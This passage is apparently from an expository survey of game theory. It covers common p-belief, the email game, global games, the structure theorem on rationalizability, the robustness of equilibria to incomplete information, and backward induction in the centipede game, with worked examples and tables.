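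Extra information can make coordination harder, because the players' beliefs have to fit together. Morris gives an example in which two players who observe nothing think an event 99 per cent likely, so the event is always common 0.99-belief. If each player instead receives a signal that narrows down the state, and the boundaries of the two players' signals overlap as the message counts do, the event is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. Although both players have learned something true, they can no longer coordinate on an action that requires more than even odds.

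Kajii and Morris describe a similar failure without any messages. Two people read a dial whose scale runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again at 0, and their readings differ by at most ε. Part of the dial is a danger zone. A person *p*-believes that the other's reading is outside the zone only if their own reading is at least ε(2*p* − 1) beyond its edge. This in effect widens the zone by that amount on each side, and each further level of belief widens it by the same amount again. With ε = 0.001 and *p* = 0.6, the zone grows by 0.0002 on each side at every level and covers the whole dial within 2,500 levels, so it is never common 0.6-belief that the readings are safe. More accurate readings increase the number of levels but don't change this result unless they are perfectly accurate, in which case a safe reading is common knowledge. The zone stops growing at *p* = ½, so one half is the dividing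 line here as well.

### Believing each link but not all of them together

The phrase "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows" describes a single chain of beliefs that alternates between the players. Its probabilistic counterpart is iterated *p*-belief, in which Ann *p*-believes the event, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes that Ann *p*-believes it, and so on, with the same chains starting from Bob. Common *p*-belief is more demanding, because at each level a player must *p*-believe that *both* players satisfy the level below.

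The two definitions coincide for knowledge, but Morris uses a small example to show that they can differ when *p* is below 1. The example has six equally likely states. *E* is the event that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and a player believes something if she gives it probability at least 0.6.

| State | States Ann thinks possible | States Bob thinks possible | Ann believes *E* | Bob believes *E* | Ann believes that Bob believes *E* |
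|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 5, 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 3, 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | No | No | No |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | No | No | No |

Suppose the state is 3. Ann is certain of *E*. Bob gives probability 2/3 to *E*, to Ann believing *E* (which she does in states 1 and 3), and to Ann believing that he believes *E* (which she does in states 3 and 4). Longer chains of belief only repeat these sets of states, so they all hold, and *E* is iterated 0.6-belief.

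But *E* is not common 0.6-belief. Both players believe *E* in states 1 and 3, but state 3 is the only state where both believe that they both believe it. In state 1, Ann can't rule out state 2, where Bob doubts *E*. For the next level of belief to hold, Bob would have to give state 3 alone a probability of at least 0.6, and he gives it only 1/3. He thinks each of two facts about Ann's beliefs is likely, but he doesn't think it likely that both are true. This can't happen with certainty, because anyone who is certain of each fact is certain of both together.

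For any *p* below 1 and any *r* above one half and no greater than *p*, Morris constructs a case in which an event is almost always iterated *p*-belief but never common *r*-belief. For example, an event can be iterated 0.999-belief nearly all the time without ever being common 0.501-belief. His construction for these numbers uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. He calls this a very loose upper bound on the number needed, and his lower bound is nine. But if the number of states is fixed in advance, iterated belief with a probability close enough to 1 does imply common *p*-belief.

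Behaviour follows common *p*-belief in such cases. In a game Morris considers, both players get 9 if they act together and a player who acts alone loses 10, so acting requires a confidence of at least 10/19, or about 0.526, that the other player will act. He places this game in his large example, where there is nearly always iterated 0.999-belief that these are the payoffs, yet repeated deletion still eliminates acting for every type. Iterated *p*-belief matters instead for what happens when players start with some plan and repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's previous plan.

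These differences matter much less when players need less than 50 per cent confidence to take an action. If an event is iterated 0.4-belief 99 per cent of the time, Morris's bound implies that it is common 0.4-belief at least 97 per cent of the time.

### Measuring the distance between beliefs

Common *p*-belief is one way to be close to common knowledge. But in many applications the players lack common knowledge of the payoffs even if the model is exactly right, so a theorist who worries that the model is slightly wrong needs a way to compare any two types.

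One approach is to compare beliefs order by order. A type's first-order beliefs are about the payoffs, its second-order beliefs are about the payoffs and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. A sequence of types approaches a given type in the product topology if, for every fixed *k*, the types' beliefs up to order *k* approach those of the given type. Players approach common knowledge in this sense as their message counts rise, because with a high enough count, any given number of orders match those under common knowledge.

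In *Topologies on types*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) use a version of the mail game to show what this measure misses. Two players who invest together get 1 each in the good state, a player who invests alone loses 2, and not investing gives 0. Investing is rationalizable if the good state is common knowledge, but not at any finite message count. The expected loss from investing is more than one half at every finite count and disappears only in the limit.

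The product topology still gives one of the two kinds of continuity. If an action is rationalizable for each type in a sequence that converges to a given type, it is rationalizable for that type too. Small errors therefore don't create behaviour that the exact model excluded, although they can remove behaviour that it allowed.

Dekel and colleagues therefore define closeness by behaviour. For each type, game and action, they find the smallest mistake, measured in payoff, that players must be allowed to make for the action to be rationalizable. A sequence of types converges in their strategic topology if this number converges for every action in every game, so by construction the number cannot jump in the limit. But the definition refers only to behaviour, so it does not tell a theorist which beliefs are close.

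Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010), in *Uniform topologies on types*, supply a condition on beliefs. They measure the distance between two types at every order and take the largest of these distances:

$$d(t,t') = \sup_{k \ge 1} d^k(t,t').$$

For this to shrink to zero, beliefs at all orders must converge at the same rate. The mail game fails this condition because, however many messages are sent, beliefs at some higher order remain far from those under common knowledge. Chen and colleagues prove that this uniform closeness is enough for convergence in the strategic topology. It is also necessary if the limiting type belongs to a model with finitely many types, as in most applied work. In that case, behaviour jumps in some game whenever uniform closeness fails. If the limit is common knowledge of the payoffs, uniform closeness amounts to common *p*-belief with *p* approaching 1, so their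 theorem extends Monderer and Samet's to limits where the players are still uncertain.

Dekel and colleagues prove that, for any one game, a suitable finite model can approximate the behaviour of any type as closely as one likes. Chen and colleagues add that the right finite model generally depends on the game. So a theorist who is designing a game, such as an auction, can't choose the types first and assume that they will work for every design.

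Rubinstein's subtitle puts "almost common knowledge" in quotation marks. One can object to the phrase because the mail game is nowhere near common knowledge by the uniform measure. This objection is only to the label, since Rubinstein himself concluded that the players are far from common knowledge.

### Games of pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither wants to coordinate. Each such game has a value, the payoff the first player gets in every equilibrium. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) measures the distance between two arrangements of information by the most that replacing one with the other can change the value of a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1.

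By this measure, the mail game does approach common knowledge as the network improves. If each player is nearly always at least 1 − ε sure of the state, the value of a zero-sum game differs by at most 20ε from its value under common knowledge of the state. In the mail game, Ann always knows the state, and Bob is wrong with probability below ε even when he has received no message. So if one message in ten thousand is lost, the value can change by at most 0.002. The confirmations after the first message hardly matter, because a signal has value in a zero-sum game only if it gives one player useful information on its own, and information that only helps the players coordinate has no value to opponents.

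This continuity applies to average payoffs before the players receive their information, but not necessarily to what each type does. Gensbittel and colleagues also find exceptions when the limiting arrangement has uncountably many possible signals. The continuity also requires the games to be zero-sum. When they apply a similar distance to equilibrium payoffs in all games, any two arrangements from a broad class are either equivalent or as far apart as the scale allows.

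The limit on disagreement also loosens gradually as common knowledge weakens. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior can't have common knowledge that they now give an event different probabilities. Monderer and Samet proved an approximate version. Under Morris's bound, if the disagreement is common *p*-belief, the two probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − *p*), which is 0.02 when *p* = 0.99. Unlike the results on coordination, this one needs only that the disagreement would be common *p*-belief if the two ignored some of their information, so learning more can't undo the bound.

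### Messages that arrive late

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when messages are sure to arrive. Suppose Ann's message to Bob takes either one or two seconds, and Bob doesn't know when she sent it. After two seconds Ann knows that he has it. But he may have only just received it, in which case he thinks she may have sent it one second ago and may still be unsure whether it has arrived. Each further second of waiting adds another level of knowledge, but no amount of waiting adds them all. Halpern and Moses traced the difficulty to the general fact that common knowledge of something new must reach everybody at the same instant. Since no two people perceive anything at exactly the same instant, it would follow that a handshake never makes a deal common knowledge.

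Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, respond by changing the definition. They tie each person's knowledge to an event that person experiences instead of to a shared moment. When Ann sends the message, she knows that when Bob receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on without end. If carrier pigeons always arrive, the content of a note that takes seven or eight hours to arrive is common knowledge in this sense between the sender at dispatch and the receiver at delivery. Where knowledge does not change over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

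In one example of the new definition, two generals want to attack at sundown and must begin preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are favourable and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the old definition, they don't have common knowledge of the conditions before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Yet there is an equilibrium in which the first general starts preparing when he sends the emissary and the second when he meets him. These are the two events between which the news is common knowledge under the new definition.

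Gonczarowski and Moses point out that their definition does not cover the mail game. It requires events that either all happen, perhaps at different times, or all fail to happen. A delayed emissary's departure and arrival meet this requirement, because every departure leads to an arrival. In Rubinstein's game any message may get lost, so Ann can't be certain that Bob's event will ever happen. When the generals' losses from a failed attack are finite, Gonczarowski and Moses also replace knowledge with *p*-belief in the new definition, and how confident each general must be again depends on the payoffs.

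## How many games are this fragile?

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found the same effect as Rubinstein with a much more ordinary doubt, a small error in each player's observation of the payoffs, so the effect doesn't depend on his unusual message system. Weinstein and Yildiz then proved, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, that under broad conditions every game with more than one rationalizable outcome is fragile in this way. Later researchers have disputed how small these doubts are and studied what happens when the players have fewer things to doubt.

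### A small error in observing the payoffs

In Carlsson and van Damme's game, Ann and Bob each decide whether to attack. The number θ measures how favourable the conditions are.

| | Bob: Attack | Bob: No Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Attack | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Ann: No Attack | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Attacking is worth θ minus the probability that the other player doesn't attack, and not attacking is worth 0. When θ is above 1, Attack is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. When θ is below 0, No Attack is dominant. When θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, both players attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking.

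Now suppose each player observes θ with a small error of her own. Carlsson and van Damme showed that, under mild conditions, each player's only rationalizable action is then Attack if her signal is above 1/2 and No Attack if it is below.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose that θ is equally likely to take any value over a wide range, and that each signal's error is equally likely to be anything between −0.01 and 0.01. A player whose signal is below 0 expects θ to be negative, so she doesn't attack. If Ann's signal is 0.01, she expects θ to be 0.01, but there is a 12.5 per cent chance that Bob's signal is below 0. Attacking is therefore worth at most 0.01 − 0.125 = −0.115 to her. The same calculation rules out attacking for every signal below about 0.016. Since Bob can work this out too, the next round of reasoning rules out attacking for signals up to about 0.031, and so on.

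A player whose signal is at the edge of the region where attacking has been ruled out thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below her own. Attacking is then worth at most her signal minus 1/2, so the region grows until it reaches 1/2. The same reasoning works downwards from signals above 1, where players certainly attack, and also stops at 1/2. With smaller errors in the signals, the reasoning takes more rounds but still ends at 1/2.

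Theorists call games of this kind global games. The risk-dominant action is Attack when θ is above 1/2 and No Attack when θ is below it. Carlsson and van Damme therefore argued that theorists should predict the risk-dominant equilibrium even when θ is common knowledge, since in practice there is always some error.

### Moving the switch point

This argument relies on a particular kind of error. Morris and Shin changed the example by giving the players a public signal *y* as well as their private ones. Each player again has only one rationalizable action, but the switch point now depends on *y*. Weinstein and Yildiz derive the equation for the switch point *x* when the errors are very small:

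$$x = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\pi}\,(x-y)\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Solving it gives these values:

| Public signal *y* | A player attacks if her private signal is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.045 |

This is surprising because the private signals are far more accurate than the public one. Suppose private signals have a standard error of 0.001, which in this model means the public signal has a standard error of about 0.02. If *y* = 0 and Ann's private signal is 0.6, the public signal lowers her estimate of θ only to 0.5985. But the two private signals are so close together that this shift of 0.0015 has a much larger effect on her guess about whether Bob's signal is below her own. She thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that it is. If he attacks only when his signal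 is above 0.6, attacking is worth about −0.26 to her.

For any θ between 0 and 1, some public signal therefore makes players with private signals near θ attack, and another makes them hold back. In both cases, as the errors shrink, their beliefs at every order approach those they would have if θ were common knowledge.

### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this freedom to select either outcome is general. They assume richness, which means that every action of every player is dominant in some possible state. Under this assumption, for any type from a model with finitely many types and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are types with arbitrarily close beliefs for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. Beliefs are close here in the product topology, so they must nearly match up to some high order but can differ beyond it.

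They illustrate the theorem with two versions of the mail game, using the attack game's payoffs. In both versions the players learn that θ = 2/5, so each would get 0.4 from a joint attack and −0.6 from attacking alone. If that value of θ were common knowledge, both actions would be rationalizable.

In the first version, θ is initially equally likely to be −2/5 or 2/5. Ann sees the value of θ. If it is 2/5, the computers exchange messages, each of which has a one-half chance of getting lost. Ann doesn't attack when θ is −2/5. If Bob has received no message, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −2/5, so he doesn't attack either. A player whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it got lost, so attacking is worth at most 2/5 − 2/3 = −4/15. As in Rubinstein's game, nobody ever attacks.

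The second version replaces −2/5 with 6/5, a value at which Ann is sure to attack. Bob now attacks if he has received no message, because he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Ann is attacking. If Ann has sent one message and heard nothing, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Bob received nothing and will attack. Attacking is therefore worth at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15 to her, so she attacks. The same reasoning applies at every higher message count.

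In either version, a long exchange gives a player the same long chain of knowledge that θ = 2/5. Her choice depends on what she believes would have happened if the exchange had stopped almost immediately.

The general proof constructs such beliefs directly, without messages. Take the game from the beginning, in which Ann and Bob both get 3 from (*u*, *l*), 1 from (*d*, *r*) and nothing otherwise. Ann may have to play *d* even though (*u*, *l*) seems the clear choice, since it gives both players more and is also risk-dominant. Suppose she knows these payoffs but is certain that Bob believes he has other payoffs, under which *r* is dominant. She then expects him to play *r*, so she has to play *d*. To move the mistaken belief one level higher, suppose instead she is certain that Bob knows the true payoffs but wrongly believes that *d* is dominant for her. She again expects him to play *r* and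 has to play *d*. Repeating this step moves the mistaken belief to as high a level as one likes.

These beliefs couldn't come from a common prior, because each player is certain of something false about the other. But Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the theorem still holds when all types must come from finite models with a common prior.

However, a prediction is stable when a type has only one rationalizable action, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because all sufficiently close types then have that same action. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that types with a unique rationalizable action are "generic" in a topological sense, meaning that such types exist arbitrarily close to every type and that small enough changes in beliefs preserve their uniqueness. They warn that this doesn't mean few types have several rationalizable actions, since a set can be generic in this sense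 without being probable.

So the mail game is typical of games with several rationalizable outcomes. These games have several outcomes because the analysis ignores beliefs at very high orders, and specifying those beliefs in different ways leads to different unique predictions.

### What is left for equilibrium refinements

Since many games have several equilibria, theorists have proposed refinements, which are rules for discarding some of them. For example, one refinement keeps the risk-dominant equilibrium, and another keeps the equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff. Weinstein and Yildiz imagine a researcher who can observe the players' beliefs only up to some finite order, with a little error. She wants her predictions to hold in every model that fits her observations. They prove that a refinement's prediction meets this requirement only if it holds for all rationalizable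 strategies, in which case she could have made it without the refinement.

Suppose an analyst predicts a joint attack in the attack game with θ = 2/5 because it gives both players a higher payoff. She can't rule out that the players have small private errors like those in Carlsson and van Damme's model, in which case they won't attack. If she predicts No Attack because it is risk-dominant, she can't rule out a very encouraging public signal, in which case they will attack. Her refinement must select the unique outcome in each of these models, so in one of them it contradicts its original prediction.

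Weinstein and Yildiz later extended the theorem to games without a last round. They found that no refinement can robustly rule out any individually rational outcome in bargaining or in repeated games with sufficiently patient players. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee whatever the others do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with sufficiently patient players, both permanent defection and permanent cooperation qualify.

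### When the original game is very probable

In the paired mail games, θ = 2/5 has a prior probability of only one half. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, use a stricter standard for what counts as a small doubt. They call a game with uncertainty close to the original if, with high prior probability, every player has the original payoffs and knows it. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium with nearly the same overall behaviour.

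This requirement does not remove the fragility. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020), a survey, modifies the mail game so that the payoffs are almost always the original ones. Two players each get 1 if both attack, a player who attacks alone loses 2, and a player who does not attack gets 0. They exchange messages that do not affect these payoffs, except that not attacking is dominant for player 1 if she has received exactly, say, fifty messages. When one message in ten gets lost, this happens less than once in 100,000 exchanges.

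Yet in the only equilibrium, nobody ever attacks. A player needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will join in. If player 2 has received 49 or 50 messages, he thinks it at least 47 per cent likely that player 1 has received exactly 50 and won't attack, so he doesn't attack either. Player 1 therefore doesn't attack when she has received 49 or 51 messages, and the same reasoning extends to every other count, higher or lower.

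Even a game with only one Nash equilibrium can be fragile in this sense. In an example from the 1995 paper, three players arranged in a circle each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe gives ¼ for certain. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if the next player chooses the opposite face, −1 if the next player chooses the same face, and 0 if the next player chooses Safe. The only equilibrium is for all three to play Safe. Kajii and Morris add a tiny chance that two of the players have different payoffs and are sure to choose particular faces. The third player can then guess the next player's face with a probability of at least two-thirds, so choosing the opposite face gives her an expected payoff of at least ⅓, more than Safe's ¼. The player who wants to differ from her can then predict her choice, and the same reasoning continues through all the players' types, so nobody ever plays Safe.

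Other equilibria do survive, and *p*-dominance helps to identify them. Each player *i* can now have her own threshold $p_i$, and her part in the equilibrium is a best reply whenever she thinks the others will play theirs with probability at least $p_i$. In the attack game with θ = 2/5, No Attack is best for anyone who thinks it at least 40 per cent likely that the other won't attack. No Attack is therefore 0.4-dominant, while Attack is only 0.6-dominant.

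Kajii and Morris prove that a *p*-dominant equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds add up to less than 1. Their proof uses what they call the critical path result. Let *E* be the event that all players have the original payoffs and know it. If the thresholds add up to less than 1, then

$$P(C^p(E)) \ge 1 - (1-P(E))\,\frac{1-\min_i p_i}{1-\sum_i p_i}.$$

By the theorem, an event that is likely enough in advance is usually common *p*-belief for low enough *p*, however the players get their information. With two players and thresholds of 0.4, the fraction is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the payoffs are right with probability 0.99, they are common 0.4-belief with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97. By Monderer and Samet's theorem, there is an equilibrium in which, at least 97 per cent of the time, neither player attacks.

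The guarantee weakens quickly as the thresholds approach one half:

| Each of two players' thresholds | Fraction | Least probability of common *p*-belief when *P*(*E*) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.9825 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.945 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 or more | – | No guarantee |

The result in the last row cannot be improved. If the thresholds add up to 1 or more, an event can have probability arbitrarily close to 1 without ever being common *p*-belief. Keeping the sum below 1 is harder with more players, since ten players need an average threshold below 0.1.

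Apart from a few borderline cases, every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, the risk-dominant one is robust. Oyama (2015), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, shows more generally that no other equilibrium is robust when each player's equilibrium action is her only best reply above her threshold and the thresholds add up to less than 1. Kajii and Morris also find that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that lets players coordinate their choices through private signals. This result covers two-player zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium.

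### Why the two approaches disagree

For θ = 2/5, both approaches yield a nearby game in which nobody attacks, but only one yields a nearby game in which everybody must attack.

A player attacks only if she thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. For Attack to spread through a mail game, each player must therefore be more than 60 per cent sure that the exchange stopped at the earlier of the two steps she considers possible. If the players share a prior, each step must then be less than two-thirds as likely as the one before. The probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the state that starts the process, θ = 6/5, must have a prior probability above one third. In Weinstein and Yildiz's version its prior probability is one half, so Kajii and Morris don't count this version as close to the original game. For No Attack to spread, players need only 40 per cent confidence,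 so later steps can be as likely as earlier ones, and the state that starts the process can be extremely rare.

The public-signal example differs from the original in the same way. With the errors used above, a public signal of 0 when θ is about 0.6 would be wrong by 30 standard errors. Such a signal would almost never occur, but it would have a large effect on players who saw it.

The better approach therefore depends on whether the prior describes anything real. Sometimes the players do start from a stage with known probabilities before they learn anything, as when a company runs the same message system thousands of times a day. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a researcher can then make stronger predictions. Suppose she gives each of their two mail games a prior probability of 1 per cent, and gives 98 per cent to common knowledge that θ = 2/5. If she finds that Bob's beliefs match common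 knowledge through ten orders, she should be more than 99.99 per cent sure that θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, because the mail games rarely produce exchanges long enough to create such beliefs. She can then reasonably apply her preferred refinement.

But they think many situations have no such stage. The players simply have certain beliefs, and Harsanyi invented the prior as a way to describe them. A researcher who knows only some of those beliefs can't tell what the prior would be, so she can't use it to dismiss a model.

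Kajii and Morris's result also depends on the players sharing a prior. They give an example in which two players with different priors each think an event very likely in advance, such as 99 per cent, yet it is never common *p*-belief, even for a small *p*. At every step, each player is nearly certain that the other's information is one place nearer to the case where the event fails. With a common prior, they could both be this confident at every step only if that case were fairly likely.

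Their survey also finds that the fragility requires the players' information to be related. If the players' types are nearly statistically independent, every strict equilibrium survives if the doubt is small enough. When Ann's type reveals almost nothing about Bob's, a rare exception can't spread from one type to the next, and the original payoffs are common *p*-belief for *p* near 1.

### Doubting fewer things

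In an auction, richness means that for every possible bid, however absurd, there is a state in which that bid is best regardless of what anyone else does. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that it is then not even common knowledge that bidders prefer to pay less. He asks how much of the structure theorem still holds without richness.

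Penta starts with the actions that are dominant in some state the players consider possible. He then repeatedly adds every action that is the only best reply to some belief about the state and the actions already on the list, until the list stops growing. If a rationalizable action is on the final list and can be justified by a belief that the opponents will also choose from their lists, it is the only rationalizable action for some types arbitrarily close to the player's own.

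The list can grow quickly. In Penta's example, two people decide how much of a public good to provide. Each proposes 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and they get the average of their proposals. Both want that average to be as close as possible to the ideal quantity θ, which can take the same five values. The only dominant proposals are 0 when θ is 0 and 1 when θ is 1. But if a player expects the other to propose 0 and thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or ¼, she wants an average of ⅛, so her only best proposal is ¼. Similar beliefs justify ½ and ¾, so one round puts all five proposals on the list.

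If it is common knowledge that θ = ½, all five proposals are rationalizable, although the obvious prediction is that both players propose ½. For each proposal, there are types with nearly the same beliefs for whom it is the only rationalizable choice. These players are certain of the rules and of each other's aims, and at some high order of belief they doubt only which quantity is ideal.

Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2022), in *Robust refinement of rationalizability with arbitrary payoff uncertainty*, identify exactly which refinements are robust for any set of facts about payoffs that remain common knowledge. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for Weinstein and Yildiz's criticism of global games to hold. When the condition fails, some refinements are robust, and their examples include first-price auctions and competition between firms that choose how much to produce. Earlier,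 in *The robust selection of rationalizability* (2014), they required a selected action to survive both small mistakes about payoffs and changes in higher-order beliefs. Among types with several rationalizable actions, "almost all" selections fail this test.

### Games with several moves

Richness is especially restrictive when players take turns. A strategy includes plans for situations that may never arise. When a situation doesn't arise, a player's plan for it can't affect her payoff, so no state can make one complete strategy strictly better than all the others. Theorists have used weaker versions of richness for such games, but Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) argues that even these remove much of what makes the games interesting. If every strategy makes sense in some state, a player who sees a surprising move can always explain it by unusual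 payoffs, so she learns little about what her opponent intends to do next.

Wang drops richness. He starts with the strategies consistent with rationality and with common belief in rationality at the beginning of the game. The structure theorem holds for these strategies exactly when each one that is rationalizable for some type is also the only rationalizable strategy for some type with the same information about payoffs. Where this condition fails, some refinements can be robust. According to Wang, one refinement is always robust. It requires players to keep believing their opponents are rational after a surprise, as long as some rational strategy could explain the moves so far. This refinement excludes no strategies under richness, but it can exclude some when fewer payoffs are possible.

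A small doubt can even make a prediction more precise. In one of Wang's applications, two players choose at the same time, but they may doubt at some higher order whether one can see the other's choice. A player's Stackelberg action is the one she would choose if she moved first and her opponent saw it. Whatever the details of the doubt, a robust prediction is that each player chooses either her own Stackelberg action or the best reply to her opponent's. If it is common knowledge that one player can't move second, the prediction can narrow to the outcome this player would choose as leader.

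These positive results still depend on what the players are sure of about each other. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) proves a partial structure theorem for nearly all finite dynamic games, even when the original model does not satisfy richness. Richness at some higher order of beliefs is enough. For example, a player may consider only a few payoffs possible but suspect that her opponent considers many more, or suspect that her opponent suspects this of her.

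### Games that are uncertain from the start

Kajii and Morris began with games whose payoffs are common knowledge. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) extend that approach to games in which the players are already unsure of the payoffs, and find a new kind of fragility.

In their main example, two players each choose α or β, and two states are equally likely. In one state both players get 1 if their actions match, in the other they both get 1 if their actions differ, and otherwise they get 0. Neither player knows anything about the state beyond these odds, so every pair of actions gives each player an expected payoff of ½, and any behaviour is an equilibrium.

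Morris and Ui then number the possible situations 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each slightly less likely than the one before. In situation 0, which is very rare, α is dominant for player 1 and player 2 wants to differ from her. In odd-numbered situations the players want to match, and in the remaining even-numbered ones they want to differ. Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, while player 2 can't tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. Apart from player 1 in situation 0, both players remain almost completely unsure which payoffs apply. But when they reason step by step from situation 0, only one pattern of play survives:

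| Situation | Aim | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match | β | β |
| 2 | Differ | β | α |
| 3 | Match | α | α |
| 4 | Differ | α | β |

The pattern then repeats. The players always succeed and get 1, even though neither learns which state is true. No ordinary equilibrium of the original game comes close to this, because independent choices can't depend on a state that neither player observes. So none of these equilibria is robust. The only robust outcome is the one in the table. To reach it in the original game, the players would need a device that sends them private recommendations related to the state.

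Morris and Ui also give a general condition for robustness. In some games, a single function, called a potential, gives any player's gain or loss from switching actions. The outcomes that maximize its expected value are robust as a set, if recommendations of this kind are allowed. If each player is also more willing to take a higher action when the others do, and only one ordinary equilibrium maximizes the potential, that equilibrium is robust by itself. Morris and Ui apply this to a version of the global game in which neither action is ever dominant, so Carlsson and van Damme's argument has no signal to start from. In the robust equilibrium, both players still choose the risk-dominant action in every state.

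## Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Theorists disagree about what exact common knowledge of rationality predicts in games with several moves. We need to know this prediction before we can say that a small doubt about rationality overturns it. The usual test case is the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

### The centipede game

In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) describes the game with two stacks of coins, one worth $2 and the other $1. Ann can end the game by taking the larger stack and leaving Bob the smaller one, or she can pass both stacks to Bob. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and Bob faces the same choice. If he passes too, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack and Ann chooses again. In the three-move version, if she passes a second time, the umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and Bob has to take it.

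| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody takes before the end | 3 | 6 |

By backward induction, Ann would take at move 3, so Bob would take at move 2, and so Ann takes at move 1. The prediction is the same for any number of moves. In a hundred-move version, Ann takes $2 and leaves Bob $1, although by move 99 the stacks would have grown to $100 and $99. People in experiments rarely play this way.

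### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in 1995 that, in games of perfect information, common knowledge of rationality at the start leads to backward induction. In these games, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem also assumes that a player about to move never gets the same payoff from two endings that are still possible.

His definition asks little of a player at any single point in the game: she must not know of another strategy that would give her more from there on. But she has to meet this condition at every point where she might have to move, including points she knows the players will never reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality. In symbols, let $G_v(t)$ be the event that strategy $t$ would give player $i$ more than her own strategy does if play started from point $v$, and let $K_i$ mean "$i$ knows that". Player $i$ is rational if

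$$\neg K_i\,G_v(t)\quad\text{for every } v \text{ and } t,$$

where $v$ ranges over all the points at which she might move and $t$ over all her strategies.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the proof, which works backwards through the game. In the coin game, Ann's strategy must be to take at move 3, because she knows that taking gives her 4 instead of 3. Common knowledge of rationality means that Bob knows this about her strategy. He therefore knows that taking at move 2 would give him 4 and passing would give him 3, so it would be irrational for his strategy to be to pass there. His strategy is therefore to take, and Ann, who knows this, takes at move 1. The proof relies on what the players know before the game begins, so Bob's plan for move 2 has to make sense given what he knew about Ann before she passed.

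### What should Bob think if Ann passes?

If Ann does pass, Bob sees something that the theorem ruled out. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that this possibility matters even if she never passes. A rational player keeps to the predicted path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that when deciding how to respond. *Grappling With the Centipede* also raises the worry that a player's own disposition to act rationally may weaken after a long run of irrational moves.

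Reny showed in 1988 that once Ann has passed, the players cannot all remain certain of each other's rationality, certain of that certainty, and so on. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, lists some theories that Bob might then adopt. He might think Ann chooses at random and is as likely to pass again as not. Passing is then worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 to him, more than the 4 he gets by taking, so he should pass. Or he might think Ann is rational and passed because she expected him to think she was choosing at random. In that case she will take at move 3, so he should take now. In a longer game, he might also think she is rational but doubts that he is.

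Bob should pass if he thinks Ann is more than one-third likely to pass again. He can no longer infer how likely that is from common knowledge of rationality, because that assumption has just failed. If Ann thinks Bob is more than one-third likely to pass, she does better by passing on her first move.

This problem doesn't arise in Aumann's model, because the players know that everyone would return to backward induction after any deviation. Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, compares these players to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure that he won't fall off his wall and that the King's men would pick him up if he did.

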